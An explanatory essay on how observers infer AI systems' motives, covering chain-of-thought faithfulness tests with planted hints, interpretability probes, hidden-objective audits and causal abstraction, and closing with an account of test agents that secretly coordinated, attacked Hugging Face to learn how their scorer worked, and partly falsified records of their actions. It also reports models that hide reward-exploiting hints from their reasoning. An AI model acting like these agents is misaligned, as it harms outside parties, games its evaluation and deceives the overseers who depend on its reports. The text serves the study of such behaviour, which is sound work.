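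A correlation does not depend on scale. If three concepts have effects of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the explanations cite them 0%, 1% and 2% of the time, the correlation is 1 even though the explanations hardly ever cite any of them. With only two concepts, such as quiet and charging, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, unless the two have equal effects or are cited equally often. Matton and colleagues pool the questions partly because each contains so few concepts. They also assume one can change each concept without changing the others, which an observer cannot do on a ward where the lights always go off at bedtime.

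### Planted hints

In a simpler test, researchers plant a single influence and check whether the model acknowledges it in its chain of thought, the reasoning steps that many language models write before they answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers, then examine the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

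*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that included one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

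These rates determine what an observer can conclude when the chain of thought doesn't mention a possible influence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a hint changed an answer, and knows that the chain of thought wrongly credits 5% of the hints that have no effect. If it mentions 89.9% of the hints that do have an effect, the lack of a mention lowers the probability to about 0.10. If it mentions only 39.7% of them, the probability falls only to about 0.39.

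The rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

It also matters which text the observer reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open-weight model:

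| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An observer would find the hint in about a third of these cases by reading only the answers, and in 88% by also reading the reasoning. This comparison and the one Young discusses, which shows a similar gap, both searched for keywords. A model that writes "the note suggests B, but I should work it out" has mentioned the hint without admitting that it had any effect. Young therefore goes too far in interpreting the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers.

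How often a model acknowledges what influenced its answer varies with the kind of influence. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An observer who has measured a model's honesty about one kind of influence therefore knows little about its honesty where training rewarded the behaviour.

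Most of a chain of thought may contain no information about what tipped the decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning behind opposite answers to the same question. The steps stayed very similar, and usually only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did. Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. Young describes work on Claude models in which the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Where such changes don't affect the answer, the written reasoning resembles an account written after the decision was made.

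Training can make a model more likely to disclose what influenced its answer. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that rewards reasoning for its causal effect on the answer. In one example, all seven models compared correctly answered 1 to a number puzzle, but switched to 0 when a hint said 0. Most then made up a justification for 0. The model trained with the new method acknowledged the hint, as did one trained with an older method, though the older method failed in another example. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often models acknowledge hints. Training that encourages a model to acknowledge hints could also lead it to credit hints that didn't change its answer, so researchers need to count how often that happens.

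### From mechanism to beliefs and ends

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy. White-box knowledge also covers its internal parts and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for what those parts do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Suppose an engineer opens the robot and finds a stored number x, which is 1 when the light sensor reads dark and 0 otherwise. The microphone does not affect x. The program multiplies x by 2 and sends the robot down the long corridor if the result is greater than 1. This white-box knowledge establishes that the robot's choice depends on darkness and not on any sound from the patients, which the engineer could not have determined from its routes alone.

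But x could be either a belief that it is dark or a belief, based on darkness, that the patients are asleep, and the code would look the same either way. The number 2 is just as hard to label, since the program could be the quiet-seeker's or, with the signs reversed, the noise-seeker's. The engineer can therefore read every line and still face the ambiguity that the planner–reward theorems establish for policies.

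The engineer can justify labels by looking at what else the parts do. If the robot also lowers the volume of its alarm whenever x is 1, x works like a belief that someone is asleep. If it switches on its headlights instead, x works more like a belief about darkness. A belief should change with the evidence and inform many decisions, while an end should stay the same when the evidence changes. The engineer brings these assumptions about beliefs and ends to the code.

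A trained neural network may not store its preference for quiet as a single number that can be labelled. The preference might depend on thousands of parameters, in which case the observer has to calculate it from all of them. Researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to read some property from the network's internal activity. Suppose a probe for whether quiet was under consideration gives a positive reading on 90% of a quiet-only robot's trips and 20% of a charger-only robot's. A positive reading multiplies the odds in favour of quiet by 4.5. The note had already multiplied them by 1.5, so the note and the reading together raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.87.

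That calculation assumes that the note and the probe make unrelated errors. If engineers trained the probe with the robot's notes as the correct answers, the probe may have learned only to predict the notes, and the probability should stay close to 0.6. A positive reading also doesn't show that the robot used the information, because it can register that patients are asleep and still choose its route by the battery alone. To find out, the observer has to overwrite that internal state and see whether the route changes.

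### Audits where the answer is known

The observer can measure the error rates of these methods only with agents whose reasons are already known. Researchers can plant a hint to create a known influence on one answer. To create a known lasting goal, they can use a hidden-objective audit, in which they train a model to pursue an objective and then test whether auditors who have not been told the objective can discover it. Young cites work by Marks and colleagues (2025) as a demonstration that hidden objectives can persist even under careful monitoring.

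Engineers could test an auditor by building 100 quiet-only robots and 100 charger-only robots and handing them over unlabelled. If the auditor reports a charging motive in 80 of the charger-only robots and 10 of the others, the same report about the hospital's robot multiplies the odds in favour of charging by 8. A small test provides much weaker evidence, because an auditor who judged ten out of ten robots correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

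These error rates apply to the hospital's robot only if it resembles the test robots. An objective that engineers install deliberately may leave a clearer trace than one produced by ordinary training, which would lead the test to overstate the auditor's accuracy. An auditor in such a test also knows there is something to find. If every test robot has one of two objectives, the test doesn't measure how the auditor would handle a robot that follows a fixed route.

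### Can any algorithm fit any network?

To claim that a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. In causal abstraction, they test such a claim by changing the internal activity so that, according to the map, one variable takes a new value. If the algorithm is the right description, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.

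Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network fits any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In that case, this test can't show which algorithm a network uses.

The robot with a backup reason, which looks up the patients only if its battery is full, shows how this can happen. It takes the same routes as a robot that always adds both reasons together. Suppose a neural network controls the adding robot, and someone claims that the network follows the backup algorithm. They map the network's activity when the battery is low to the state "battery low, patients not looked up".

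Under the backup algorithm, the robot would take the short corridor if the battery were full and the patients still not looked up. The adding robot is never in such a state. But its network has a huge number of possible activity patterns that never occur in use, and some of them send the robot down the short corridor. The defender of the map picks one of these and declares that it means "battery full, patients not looked up". When the experimenter sets the network to this pattern, the robot takes the short corridor as predicted, but the choice of pattern guaranteed that result. Mistaking one algorithm for the other would matter, because quiet helped cause this afternoon's trip only for the adding robot.

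The natural reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Most interpretability research uses linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to a weighted sum of the network's activity. Sutter and colleagues accept that such a restriction can make the test informative, but point out that the definition of causal abstraction does not include one. Without a restriction, they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

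Whether linear maps are the right ones is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations, but that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Neuroscientists also disagree about linear maps, with some finding them too permissive and others too restrictive. The paper links the choice of maps to which changes to the network should count as tests, and to what it takes for an internal state to represent something. The pattern that supposedly means "battery full" doesn't represent a full battery, because no reading from the battery ever produces it and it therefore carries no information about the battery.

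An observer can guard against empty maps by fixing the map before testing it with new interventions. The observer can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random parameters. If that map works equally well, the original map's success is not evidence about the robot. These checks reduce the danger, but the observer still needs an assumption about how the network stores information, much as an observer of behaviour needs one about how the agent plans.

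### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action is not enough to establish a bad motive, and notes that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. Explaining why these agents acted as they did therefore required an investigation.

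Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. They also had a copy of the agents' main message board, with roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimated that the transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied.

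An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts for joining the attack. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
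| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that their task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had between three and four of these reasons on average, so the table alone doesn't show which mattered most. The same system also picked a main motive for each agent. It chose learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers.

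The agents' actions support this conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they carried on. By the logic of Ward and colleagues' test for intention, this suggests they were not after the answers alone. They might still have wanted a proper solution that led to the answer, but many of them were already confident that their own task had no such solution, and for a good share of the tasks they were right.

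The agents continued because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting an answer the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An observer who assumed the agents knew how the scoring worked would have ruled out the motive that best explains the attack.

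The belief also bears on whether to trust the written reasoning. The agents expected a hostile reader, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. Yet they wrote openly about fooling the scorer and seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. Such admissions are strong evidence for the same reason that a note naming the charger is. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, but this is weaker evidence that the agents had no such aim, because the hint experiments show how often a real influence can go unmentioned.

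The motive to help other agents is harder to assess. The classifier found it in only 21 of the 100, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Several of these thought they had little chance of passing anyway, so they may have had little to lose. Others may have treated requests from fellow agents as instructions. One researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

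Wijk and colleagues are cautious about these findings. They did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they found the two leading motives hard to separate, since an agent could want records of earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them. It made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and was one of the two models that took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of actions, though the ones they noticed were small and obvious tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

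According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine how training and deployment produced the motives behind them. That question was outside the scope of this investigation. The investigators also could not run the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they could not change its situation and see what it did. In the shutdown experiments, researchers could reword the instructions and run the model another thousand times. Here, the most useful test would have been to tell new agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer, and see whether any of them still attacked Hugging Face.
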